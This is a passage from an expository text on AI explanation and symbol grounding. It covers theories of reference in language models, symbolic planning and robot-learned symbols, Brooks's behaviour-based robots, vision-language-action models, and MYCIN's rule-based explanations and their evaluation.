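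Teleosemantic theories explain what a state represents by its function, and they explain that function by history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because that is why they persisted. Likewise, a state has the function of tracking horses if evolution or learning preserved it because it tracked horses. If a cow then triggers the state, the state fails to perform its function and misrepresents the cow as a horse.

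A language model carries information about the world indirectly, through texts shaped by their writers' dealings with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that human knowledge is often just as indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they still refer to it when they use the word.

Function is harder to establish, because a model's basic training rewards it only for predicting the next token, which is a fact about text. Their main answer is *preference tuning*, a later stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers and the developers adjust the model to favour the preferred ones. If people choose the more truthful answer, training strengthens internal states that help to produce true answers. Because the truth of an answer depends on the world, those states acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. They can have this function even in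 a model that is often wrong, so showing that a model is grounded would not show that it is reliable.

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves from transcripts of Othello games. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but researchers still found directions in its activations that encoded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. However, Othello has fixed pieces and strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't assume that ordinary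 conversation gives as clear a training signal.

The philosopher Grindrod objected in 2024 that preference tuning is a fairly marginal part of training, and that it would be odd if it made the difference between having meaning and having none. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what makes a model capable is separate from what makes its states represent something. Simple animals have states that represent the world, and a complex machine might produce impressive text without having such states.

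Their view also implies that a camera or a robot body doesn't automatically help a model's states refer to things in the world. They discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot to carry out. Since the developers never retrained the model on the robot's successes and failures, the body added nothing to what the model's states refer to. In a blog post on the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training ties perception and action to success at physical tasks.

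This account has an odd result because it makes reference depend on a model's history. If an untrained model's random starting weights happened, by a very unlikely coincidence, to match those of a fully trained model, the two would give identical answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that only the trained model's states would refer to anything. Neither inspecting a network's weights nor testing its answers could therefore settle whether it is grounded in their sense. A loan applicant would have little reason to care which of the two models a bank used, since both would refuse the same loans.

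### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them, to compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. For a person in situation *h*, P_human(*h*) is the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts. P_AI(*h*) is the set of claims that a human reader takes from the model's output. The model's answer is sound if

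P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

which is to say that it contains nothing the well-informed person could not also have concluded. Anything outside that set is a hallucination. This is a standard of support, which can differ from truth. One of their examples is a customer-service chatbot that answers a programming question correctly and still fails, because the documents it is supposed to rely on say nothing about programming.

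The diagram by Floridi and colleagues also has an arrow for experience, which leads from people to the world, but the model's route does not include it. People connect the word "snow" to snow by seeing it and feeling its coldness, and they hold one another accountable for what they say about it. The model learns patterns in the text people produce this way, and a human reader interprets its output as a claim about snow. Floridi and colleagues accept that some of a model's internal states may track the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière hold, but argue that this tracking is parasitic on grounding that people have already done.

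Both camps agree that the text's link to the world runs through the people who wrote it, but they disagree about whether such an indirect link counts. Floridi and colleagues can't reject it just for being indirect, because they accept that a person can be connected to Paris by reading reliable historical documents. Their case has to rest on the human reader's life of perceiving the world and being held responsible for claims. They extend the case to robots and models that process images, arguing that digital images and sensor readings are also only representations. This part is less convincing, since human eyes also send the brain signals rather than the objects themselves. Floridi and colleagues concede that philosophers disagree about whether a sufficiently rich coupling with the world could one day be enough.

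Harnad thinks it could. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a response to their paper, he agrees that language models lack grounding and says they are "cheating" by using an enormous store of text written by people who do have grounding. The models lack a robot's capacity to interact with the things that words refer to.

Cojocariu (May 2026) criticizes preference tuning in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, pointing out that philosophers developed the theory of function for creatures like frogs. A frog goes hungry if its fly detector fires at shadows, but a language model faces no comparable consequence. Its states survive training because human raters approved of the text they produced, so the raters provide the connection to the world. If raters reward what they believe, training may select for states that track the raters' beliefs, even where those beliefs are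 wrong. This worry doesn't depend on Cojocariu's further claim that only organisms achieve grounding.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) takes a middle position in which language models may refer to things in a derivative way that depends on human practice. Rhee objects to the picture of reference as a hook between one word and one object. People can't look into each other's heads for such hooks, so they judge that someone is talking about Paris by whether that person can distinguish the French city from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and carry on the conversation sensibly. Rhee calls this pattern a *referential profile*, and argues that training turns the traces it leaves in text into stable numerical relations. On this view, people can look for at least some of the evidence of reference by asking questions, but they could never examine the history of a network's weights that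 way.

Some experiments suggest that Harnad's dictionary contains more about the world than the thought experiment implies. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that networks trained separately on text and on images represent the same things with similar relative distances between them. Schnaus and colleagues built an image classifier by matching these two patterns of distances, without any labelled pairs. It reached 51.1 per cent accuracy on a standard test with ten categories, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Aho and colleagues gave a program known links between words and images and had it match two new words to two new images. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with roughly 21 known links, and about 90 per cent with 83.

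A few grounded words can therefore help ground many others, as "horse" and "stripes" did for "zebra". But both programs had images to match the words against, which a reader with only the dictionary lacks. Ramidi and Scharp also caution that the shared pattern may reflect the conditions under which people produced all the data, rather than a structure that any mind would find.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post raises the possibility that, even if language models refer to things, people may have no words for what the models' internal states represent. A model's training differs greatly from a human life, so its states may track features that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept. Unit h2 in the toy loan network, for which bankers have no word, is a small example of what such a state might be like. A unit like h2 might survive training because its information about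 borrowers helps predict who repays.

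## How symbols connect to action

Refusing a loan takes one decision, but a robot fetching a bottle has to carry out several actions in an order that works. Symbolic AI uses a *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a goal. A plan is a promising kind of trace because the program can report what each step contributes to the goal.

### Preconditions and effects

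A planner needs a description of every action the robot can perform. STRIPS, a planning system that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971, established the usual form. Each description lists the action's *preconditions*, the statements that must be true before the robot can perform it, and its *effects*, the statements that it makes true or false. The planner assumes that every other statement stays as it was. Most general-purpose planners now read these descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), whose design Drew McDermott led in 1998.

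*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) illustrates the form with the action of opening a door. The version below adds an action for reaching the door.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToDoor | none | AtDoor | nothing |
| OpenDoor | AtDoor, DoorUnlocked, DoorClosed | nothing | DoorClosed |

Suppose the robot is across the room from a closed but unlocked door, and the goal is to have the door open. The planner can search backwards from the goal. Only OpenDoor makes DoorClosed false. Two of its three preconditions already hold, and GoToDoor satisfies the third, so the plan is GoToDoor followed by OpenDoor.

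The table shows why the robot walked to the door. Walking made AtDoor true, OpenDoor required AtDoor, and OpenDoor achieved the goal. The robot didn't open the door straight away because AtDoor was false at the start. Both explanations draw on the lists that the planner used to find the plan, so they are faithful to the planning. Some "why not?" questions need more than these lists. If the room had a second unlocked door, both routes would be possible, and the program could justify its choice only by a further measure, such as the length of each walk.

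### What a planning symbol stands for

The table does not define AtDoor. A robot's sensors provide pixels and joint angles, which do not by themselves specify when the robot counts as being "at the door". Konidaris and colleagues treat a symbol as the name of a set of world states, together with a test the robot can run to check whether its current state is in the set. Logical operations then correspond to operations on sets. For example, "AtDoor and DoorClosed" names the states in both sets.

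In almost all earlier systems, a designer had chosen the symbols. Konidaris and colleagues asked which ones a robot needs for planning, and proved that its skills determine the answer. A *skill* here is a high-level action with its own control program, such as walking to a door while avoiding the furniture. Each skill has an *initiation set*, I, which contains the states from which the robot can start it. It also has an *image*, Im(Z, o), which contains every state where the robot might end up after performing skill o from somewhere in the set Z. A robot that starts in Z is certain to be able to perform skill o1 and then skill o2 if and only if

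Z ⊆ I1 and Im(Z, o1) ⊆ I2

The robot must be able to start the first skill from any state in Z, and every state the first skill might leave it in must be in the second skill's initiation set. Longer plans repeat the second test at each step. The goal counts as one more skill, which the robot can start only when it has reached the goal.

The robot might get stuck if and only if it could reach a state outside the next skill's initiation set. Symbols for these sets are therefore sufficient for judging any plan. They are also necessary, because any other correct test would have to draw the same distinctions.

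Take a robot whose GoToDoor skill always ends within 0.5 metres of the door, and whose OpenDoor skill works from anywhere within 0.8 metres. With *d* for the distance in metres,

{d ≤ 0.5} ⊆ {d ≤ 0.8}

and the plan is sound. If GoToDoor ends only within 1.0 metres, the robot might stop at 0.9. It would then have completed the first skill correctly and be unable to start the second. The two sets overlap, but the plan is no longer guaranteed. If the robot were equally likely to stop at any distance up to 1.0 metres, the plan would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Konidaris and colleagues also extend their theory to such cases, replacing sets of states with probability distributions.

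If a designer typed AtDoor into the table by hand, both robots would get the same plan and the same explanation of it. The explanation would be wrong for the second robot, because walking to the door doesn't ensure that the robot is where it needs to be to open it. AtDoor covers two different distances, and someone would have to measure where the robot stops to find this out, because the trace doesn't show it.

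The right symbols also change with the robot. Konidaris (2015) concludes in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* that adding new skills must result in a new representation. If engineers gave the robot a longer arm that could open the door from 1.2 metres away, the boundary that matters for planning would move to 1.2 metres, even though people's idea of being at a door would stay the same.

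### A robot that learned its own symbols

Konidaris and colleagues tried their method on Anathema Device, a two-armed robot in a room with a cupboard, a cooler and a switch for a bright light inside the cupboard. The robot had to move a water bottle from one container to the other. The researchers gave it skills such as opening the cupboard and picking up the bottle, but no symbols. They had it perform skills 167 times and recorded when each skill was available and what it changed. Each recorded state was a set of 30 numbers summarising depth images, the robot's position and the angles of its arm joints. From these data, a program built 12 action descriptions, and a standard planner used them to find a plan in 5 milliseconds.

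The robot opened the cooler but left the bottle inside. It went to the cupboard, switched off the light and opened the cupboard door. It then returned for the bottle, put it in the cupboard and closed both containers. The learned descriptions explain why it didn't take the bottle at once, because they specify that opening the cupboard requires both arms to be free. The robot switched off the light before opening the cupboard because the open door blocks the switch.

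The researchers translated these answers into English. In the program, opening the cupboard requires symbol1, symbol3 and symbol4. To find out what a symbol stood for, Konidaris and colleagues drew 200 sample states for it and averaged them into a picture. The pictures mostly matched familiar ideas, such as being in front of the cupboard. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, since a skill might depend on a combination of positions and angles that people have no name for.

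The translations can also mislead. Symbol3 stands for a range of poses in which both arms are stowed. The researchers read it as "not carrying an object", because the robot stows its arms after every skill unless it is holding something. Another symbol stands for the raised arm, and its translation is that the robot is holding the bottle. If the bottle slipped out of the gripper between the cooler and the cupboard, the arm would presumably stay raised and the translation would be false. The program also has no symbol for the bottle being in the cupboard, because the bottle was only ever in the cooler, the gripper or the cupboard, and symbols for the first two were enough. If someone took the bottle away, the robot could still plan to pick it up from the cupboard.

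One learned description wrongly gave the robot about a 4 per cent chance of flipping the light switch just by moving from the cooler to the cupboard. The error came from compressing the images of a single trial. Anyone with the translations can see the mistake, just as a clerk would notice a mistyped figure in the bank's rule.

Designers who want a robot's symbols to be familiar words can choose those words before the robot learns its skills. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) takes symbols such as HandEmpty and Grasped as given, and the robot learns skills that fit them from demonstrations of the task. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025), by contrast, describes a system that learns both the symbols and the skills from demonstrations. Starting with chosen words is probably better for explanation, as long as they draw distinctions that the robot's skills can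 rely on.

### Keeping a symbol attached to one object

A robot also needs symbols for particular objects, and each symbol must keep referring to the same object as the robot and the object move. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000) called this process *anchoring* in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*. Grounding connects "gas bottle" with gas bottles in general, while anchoring connects the symbol b1 with one bottle in one room. Coradeschi and Saffiotti divide anchoring into three functions. Find picks out an object that fits a description, Track updates the information about it while it remains in view, and Reacquire identifies it again after it has been out of sight.

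In *Have another look*, Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues tested anchoring on a robot that looked for gas bottles, with the eventual aim of finding overheated ones in burnt buildings. If the planner issues the action GoNear(b1), where b1 is "a tall green gas bottle", the vision system searches the camera image for a matching region. It then creates an anchor, a record that joins the symbol to the region and stores properties such as colour and position. The robot uses the stored position to steer.

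In one test, b1 was a bottle with a mark on its side, and an unmarked bottle stood near it. The robot found b1, went out into a corridor and came back. By then, small errors in tracking its own movements had added up, so it could not tell from the stored position which bottle was b1, and the mark was out of view. The program detected the ambiguity, halted the main plan and made a new one to inspect both bottles until it found the mark. When the two bottles were identical, inspecting them would not have helped, so the robot went to a fixed point to correct its position estimate and then identified the right bottle.

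Both recoveries depended on detecting that something was unclear. Broxvall and colleagues warn that a robot can also make a false match, for instance by mistaking a reflection for a coloured mark. The symbol b1 would then refer to the wrong bottle. Someone who asked why the robot had approached that bottle could find a valid answer in the plan, that the task was to approach b1, and miss the error. A bank has the same problem when a clerk enters one customer's income in the file of another customer with the same name. To catch such an error, an inspector needs the history of the anchor as well as the plan, including which part of which image the program matched to b1 and when the robot last had the bottle in view.

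### Acting without symbols

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that AI researchers had created many of their own difficulties by insisting on symbols. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) proposed building robots from simple behaviours that each connect sensors to motors. In his view, "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and includes every detail, so a robot that senses its surroundings often enough has little need for a symbolic description of them.

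Brooks also doubted that designers could give a robot one correct description to reason with. In a classic planning puzzle, a monkey has to reach some bananas, and the program represents the scene as boxes, bananas and what is above what. That description is useless for deciding whether the bananas are rotten.

Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. One behaviour recognised can-like shapes and drove the robot until its arm was in front of one. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped turning, without any message from the first behaviour. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can and the robot would take it, although nobody had written a behaviour for accepting cans.

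Herbert shows that a system without symbolic plans can still be explained. An engineer can say that the hand closed because something had broken the beam. But to say it closed "in order to collect the can" is to describe the designers' purpose, since no part of the program represents that goal. Brooks reported that such robots were easy to debug because people could see at a glance how they were interacting with the world. This helps people notice a fault, but finding its cause still requires knowing the robot's behaviours. Brooks added in a footnote that this approach had nothing to do with neural networks, so its merits don't automatically carry over to them.

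Rodney Brooks's 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation" made the case better known. A later historical review with the same main title quotes his complaint that critics often read him as advocating no representation at all. One of his laboratory's robots, Toto, did build a map of the landmarks it passed, by assigning a separate behaviour to each place and linking the behaviours for neighbouring places.

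Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, replied that Brooks's method works only where what a creature can currently perceive is enough to guide it. Fitting the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle may be visually demanding, but a piece in its correct place never prevents another from fitting, so present perception is enough and the player doesn't need to look ahead. A host making tea for guests does have to look ahead, to work out how many cups and how much water to prepare and to load the tray so that nothing falls on the way to the parlour. Kirsh lists other activities that go beyond present perception, such as predicting what other people will do, taking precautions against distant dangers and following advice.

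The bottle task fits Kirsh's argument well. When Anathema stands at the open cooler, everything in view favours picking up the bottle, and the reason to leave it there is a closed cupboard across the room. A robot built like Herbert would probably grab the bottle and then have no free hand for the cupboard door. An engineer could add a behaviour to prevent this, but then the engineer would have done the planning. Brooks replies to such objections that researchers should be free to tackle abilities one at a time, and that an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though elephants don't play chess.

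Kirsh's examples support looking ahead more strongly than they support using symbols. Kirsh allowed that a machine might use concepts without containing a separate token for each one. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares, 2024) explains that planning without symbolic descriptions is common. A sub-symbolic planner needs only a program that returns the next state for a given state and action, and it can treat that program as a black box. It can reject an action because the predicted result is bad, but it has no list of preconditions, so it can't cite an unmet one as a symbolic planner would.

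### Robots that turn images and instructions into movement

Many current robots use *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, which are neural networks trained first on images and text and then, as *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) describes, on recordings of robots' movements. At each step the model receives camera images, measurements of the robot's posture and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the bottle in the cupboard". It outputs a command for a short stretch of movement, which *MANGO* (2026) calls an action chunk. According to *When Does Language Matter* (2026), the output is a list of numbers, for example the speeds at which the joints should turn. A basic VLA model produces no list of preconditions and no plan that a person could read.

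Google DeepMind has released two such systems. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) described teaching robots to control their whole bodies, use their fingers precisely and work in teams. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented its successor as the company's most capable VLA model, with better dexterity, reliability and safety.

VLA models support Brooks on one point, since they connect sensing to movement without a hand-written symbolic description of the scene. But they differ from his approach because much of what they have learned about objects comes from human language and pictures. That training also lets a model write about a task before acting, and some developers build on this. *VLA-Thinker* (2026) presents a model that writes a reasoning step, requests a closer look at part of the scene if it needs one, adds the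 new image to its context and continues until it produces an action. *Towards Agentic Robots* describes another, BagelVLA, which alternates between reasoning in words, predicting what the scene will look like and generating movements. A third, τ0-VLA, has one component that selects the next subtask and another that produces the movement. To select a subtask, it sometimes searches among the options using a learned model of what would happen.

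A written step such as "open the cupboard first, because both hands must be free" looks much like an answer from a symbolic planner. But the planner checks the precondition and can't include the action in a plan unless it holds. A model that writes its reasoning has no such check, so it could write the sentence and then reach for the bottle first. An experimenter can test how much the words matter by changing them. If "cupboard" is replaced with "cooler" in the written step and the robot still heads for the cupboard, the sentence did not determine where the robot went.

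Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that written reasoning is a poor fit for movement, because a sentence describes a whole task or subtask while the robot has to choose movements on a much finer timescale. One written step can therefore span many action chunks and be "only weakly coupled to the action needed now". Their model replaces the sentences with "continuous thoughts", sets of numbers that it predicts first and then uses as shared context for generating each chunk of movement. They want this internal language to be shareable, meaning that other copies of the model can use it, and verifiable, meaning that it improves the robot's actions. Neither requirement makes it readable to people. If the method works as intended, the robot's reasoning could make its movements more precise, but the person watching would no longer have a written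 account of that reasoning.

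## How rule-based systems explain their decisions

A program that decides by rules can record the rules it used and present them as its explanation. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, became the model for this approach in *expert systems*, programs that give advice in a specialist field. It advised doctors on blood infections and later on meningitis, working out which organisms were probably responsible and which drugs to give.

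MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool for programmers. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's builders recall that Edward Shortliffe added a command that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then noticed that the same rule in English would partly explain to a doctor why the program was asking a question. Randall Davis developed this into two commands, WHY and HOW.

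### Working backwards from a goal

MYCIN reasons by *backward chaining*. It starts with a goal, such as identifying an organism, and looks for rules whose conclusions would help. Each condition in those rules that it hasn't yet settled becomes a new goal. If no rule can settle a condition, the program asks the doctor.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of a consultation about an organism from a patient's blood. Rule 3 could help to identify it, but only once the program knew which category it belonged to. Rule 37 could supply the category:

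*If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, and the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that its category is Enterobacteriaceae.*

Gram-negative bacteria don't retain a certain dye, and facultative bacteria can grow with or without oxygen. The Enterobacteriaceae family includes *E. coli*. MYCIN had already established the first three conditions, so it prompted the user to say whether the infection was acquired in hospital.

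The doctor typed WHY instead of answering MYCIN's question. MYCIN explained that the information would help determine the organism's category, listed the three conditions of rule 37 it had established, and showed the fourth, which was not yet established. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN displayed the next goal, identifying the organism, along with rule 3. The doctor then used HOW to ask how MYCIN had concluded that the organism was facultative. MYCIN cited rule 27, which had given 0.8 for "facultative" and 0.2 for "anaerobic". When the doctor asked the same about the gram stain, MYCIN displayed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

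The answers come from a *history tree*, which MYCIN builds as it works. For each goal, the tree records which rules the program tried and whether they succeeded or why they failed. WHY moves up the tree towards the main goal, and HOW moves down towards the evidence. The tree also helps MYCIN answer questions about conclusions it didn't reach. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN answered that only rule 33 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that this rule required a spherical organism, whereas this one was a rod.

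The 0.8 in rule 37 is a *certainty factor*, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions are definitely true. When they are less than certain, MYCIN takes the certainty of the weakest condition and multiplies it by the rule's own factor. Suppose the doctor answers that the infection was not acquired in hospital, and that everything except the finding about oxygen is certain. The support that rule 37 gives to Enterobacteriaceae is then

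0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

A doctor who doubts the result can follow it back to rule 27 and to the answers behind that rule.

### Why the explanation is faithful

MYCIN's explanation is faithful because the program prints the rules it executed, with the values it used. If an expert changes the factor in rule 37 from 0.8 to 0.5, both the conclusion and its explanation change, and nobody has to update the explanation separately. The bank in the earlier example gave a rule as the reason for its network's decision, but had no guarantee that the rule reflected how the network had made it.

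Two parts of the explanation still depend on the programmers' care. MYCIN composes its rules from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, and a badly worded template would misreport every rule that used it. The explanation program also can't read the code that chooses and applies the rules. As Scott and colleagues describe, programmers wrote their knowledge of that code into a set of routines, each answering one type of question. If someone changed how MYCIN selected rules without updating these routines, its answers about rules it hadn't tried could be wrong.

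### What the rules leave out

William Clancey discovered the limits of these explanations when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) reports his surprise at how little the explanations could help a student. For example, MYCIN could quote the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline," but had no representation of the reason behind it.

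The reason is that tetracycline, an antibiotic, accumulates in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. In the fuller technical report, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981), he expands the rule into a chain:

tetracycline in a child → drug deposits in growing bones → discoloured teeth → undesirable change to the body → don't give the drug

A doctor who knows the reason for the rule can also judge when to break it. If tetracycline were the only drug likely to save a seven-year-old's life, it would be worth using even though it stains teeth. A student who knew only the rule would have no grounds for making that exception.

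Clancey found other rules whose traces could mislead a careful reader. Rule 535 concerns the bacteria that might be causing a patient's meningitis, and two of its conditions are that the patient is over 17 and is an alcoholic. The rule's author assumed that children aren't alcoholics and included the age condition to spare the doctor a pointless question. MYCIN stored both conditions in the same form, so a reader of its explanation could mistake the age condition for a medical finding.

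Even the certainty factors are easy to misread. Clancey says that the factors in causal rules generally combine probability with a judgement of costs and benefits, including how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A doctor who read a factor of 0.8 as an 80 per cent chance would misunderstand the rule, although the program had reported the number correctly.

MYCIN's Rule 535 first requires that the infection is meningitis and, two conditions later, that it is bacterial. Logically, these conditions could come in any order, but MYCIN checks them in sequence, so it settles the broad type of disease before it considers particular bacteria. The experts had a sensible plan, which was to work from general categories to specific ones. They built it into the order of the conditions without writing it down, so MYCIN followed the plan but couldn't explain it.

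The order of MYCIN's questions was sometimes arbitrary. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which reflected when people had entered them, so it could ask about alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 comes before rule 543. A student watching the questions could not tell whether the experts had intended that order.

Clancey redesigned MYCIN as NEOMYCIN to make the hidden strategy explicit. NEOMYCIN puts its strategy in separate rules that don't mention any particular disease. For example, after a rule about common causes, another has the program pursue unusual causes of the current hypothesis. A separate hierarchy holds the medical knowledge, including which causes of bacterial meningitis are unusual. A student can therefore learn a general way of making a diagnosis, whereas MYCIN offered only examples of one.

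### Traces and justifications

Clancey's criticism separates a *trace*, which records what the program did, from a *justification*, which explains why doing it was sensible. People who ask why may want either. For the refused loan, the trace is that the applicant's income was below 30,000 and the debt ratio above 0.4. A justification might be that such a household has too little money left each month to cover a sudden expense. The bank's computer can apply the rule perfectly without storing this justification.

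A justification can be long, uncertain or false. The chain for tetracycline could continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, and the right place to stop depends on what the listener already knows. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype meant to choose a suitable level of detail for each user. Clancey also found that doctors often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct. Students had long learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had since discredited the explanation, but the rule was still useful.

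In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, instead calls such descriptions post-hoc design rationales. They help people interpret why somebody wrote a rule and improve it later, but they don't prove the rule correct, since a plausible rationale can still be false.

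### Keeping the reasons for the program

In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares an expert system to a cook who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The system's designers know the reason for each step, but they leave it out of the program because the program runs correctly without it.

Swartout worked with a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to try it and say their questions aloud. Some wanted to know how the program calculated a figure, which a trace could answer. Others wanted a justification. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. Still others weren't sure what the program's terms meant, such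 as whether kidney function that was abnormal but unchanging counted as "stable".

XPLAIN supplies justifications by generating the advice program and recording how it did so. It starts with two bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* contains facts, for example that digitalis and low blood potassium both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. The *domain principles* contain methods, such as checking for anything that makes a patient more sensitive to a drug and reducing the dose if it is present.

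An automatic programmer breaks an abstract goal into steps by applying the principles to the facts. From the principle about sensitivity and the fact about potassium, it derives an instruction to check the patient's potassium and lower the dose if the level is low. High calcium also makes the heart more prone to this problem, so the same principle yields a second check. If a doctor asks why the program needs the potassium level, XPLAIN can look up the derivation and explain that low potassium and digitalis together may cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

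XPLAIN's justifications come from the same derivation as the code, which makes them faithful in a way that a written comment is not. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, a concluding chapter by MYCIN's builders, MYCIN's rules had space for a written justification, but the program could not examine the associations in the rules any further. An expert could change a rule and leave the old comment in place. XPLAIN's justifications can still be medically wrong if somebody entered a false fact, but they correctly report how the program came to contain the step.

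For a system to justify its advice, developers must write down a great deal of extra knowledge. Neches, Swartout and Moore (1985) introduced a successor to XPLAIN in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*. Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems* describes how the project applied it to a program that suggests improvements to LISP code. A conventional system could contain the single rule "replace *setq* with *setf*", two commands that assign a value. To justify this advice, the new system needed definitions of programs, variables and transformations, the fact that *setf* has more general uses, and a plan for improving a program. Paris calls capturing a system's complete design rationale "a daunting task", and the project recorded only the parts it considered important for explanation.

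Designers can reuse some of this work. Swartout reports that most of the principles about sensitivity to digitalis would apply to any drug, given a new set of facts. Stating a reason also lets users dispute it. Paris concedes that some programmers may not agree that *setf* makes code easier to maintain, but those who see the reason know which claim they are rejecting.

### Testing the advice

A justification shows why experts thought a rule was sensible, but a test is needed to show whether the rules together give good advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult meningitis cases, which a doctor unfamiliar with its methods had selected from hospital records. Five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same case summaries. Including MYCIN's advice and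 the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions.

Eight experts from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who wrote them or that one prescriber was a computer program. A prescription counted as acceptable if the expert considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most experts, out of 10 | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
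|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the most acceptable ratings, but its lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant overall. The study is good evidence that MYCIN could match specialists on hard meningitis cases but, with so few cases, weak evidence that it was better than the best of them. The experts also disagreed with one another. In one case, four prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while four others added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

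The experts saw only the prescriptions, so MYCIN's explanations did not affect its score. A doctor who learned of the results would have some reason to rely on the program for similar cases without asking it for an explanation. The study could not show whether the explanations helped doctors recognise bad advice, because nobody in it used them.

### Why MYCIN stayed out of the hospital

Doctors never used MYCIN routinely. *Major Lessons from This Work* records that its builders meant to test it on hospital wards but never did. They retired its knowledge base in 1978. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives their reasons. Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics and felt no need for help. To consult MYCIN, a doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many about laboratory results already stored on other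 Stanford computers. A session could take 30 minutes to an hour. Two of the project's medical experts were also leaving, money for extending the knowledge base was hard to find, and the researchers had become more interested in building something new.

Doctors in a survey said the most important requirement for a medical advice program was that it could explain its reasoning. MYCIN met that requirement better than most programs of its time, but its builders still expected doctors to reject it because it was slow and inconvenient, not because of its explanations. The team's next system, ONCOCIN, advised on cancer treatment and was in limited use at a Stanford clinic from May 1981. It took doctors five to seven minutes and replaced a form they would otherwise have filled in by hand.

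### Rules behind a neural network

Many current systems combine explicit rules or facts with a neural network. Penn State's welding project, for example, uses a graph of engineering facts that holds the kind of causal knowledge MYCIN lacked, so the system could tell a welder to change a setting and explain why.

If a user kept asking HOW, MYCIN's chain of explanations ended with an answer that a doctor had typed, and the doctor could look at the laboratory report again. In the welding system, the chain would end with the network's finding that there are pores in the weld. The welder can inspect the metal for pores, but the symbolic explanation doesn't show how the network reached its finding, a limitation that Marra and colleagues note of neuro-symbolic systems generally.

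## How far people can follow a symbolic model

MYCIN showed a doctor one rule at a time, and a rule with four conditions takes only a few lines. The third premise of the argument for symbols is that people can follow a trace and check it. This is easy to accept for a program like MYCIN, but harder for a decision tree with hundreds of branches, even if every branch tests something with a familiar name. Computer scientists have proved how much computation it takes to extract a short reason from different kinds of model, and other researchers have measured what people can do with symbolic models.

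### Three kinds of understanding

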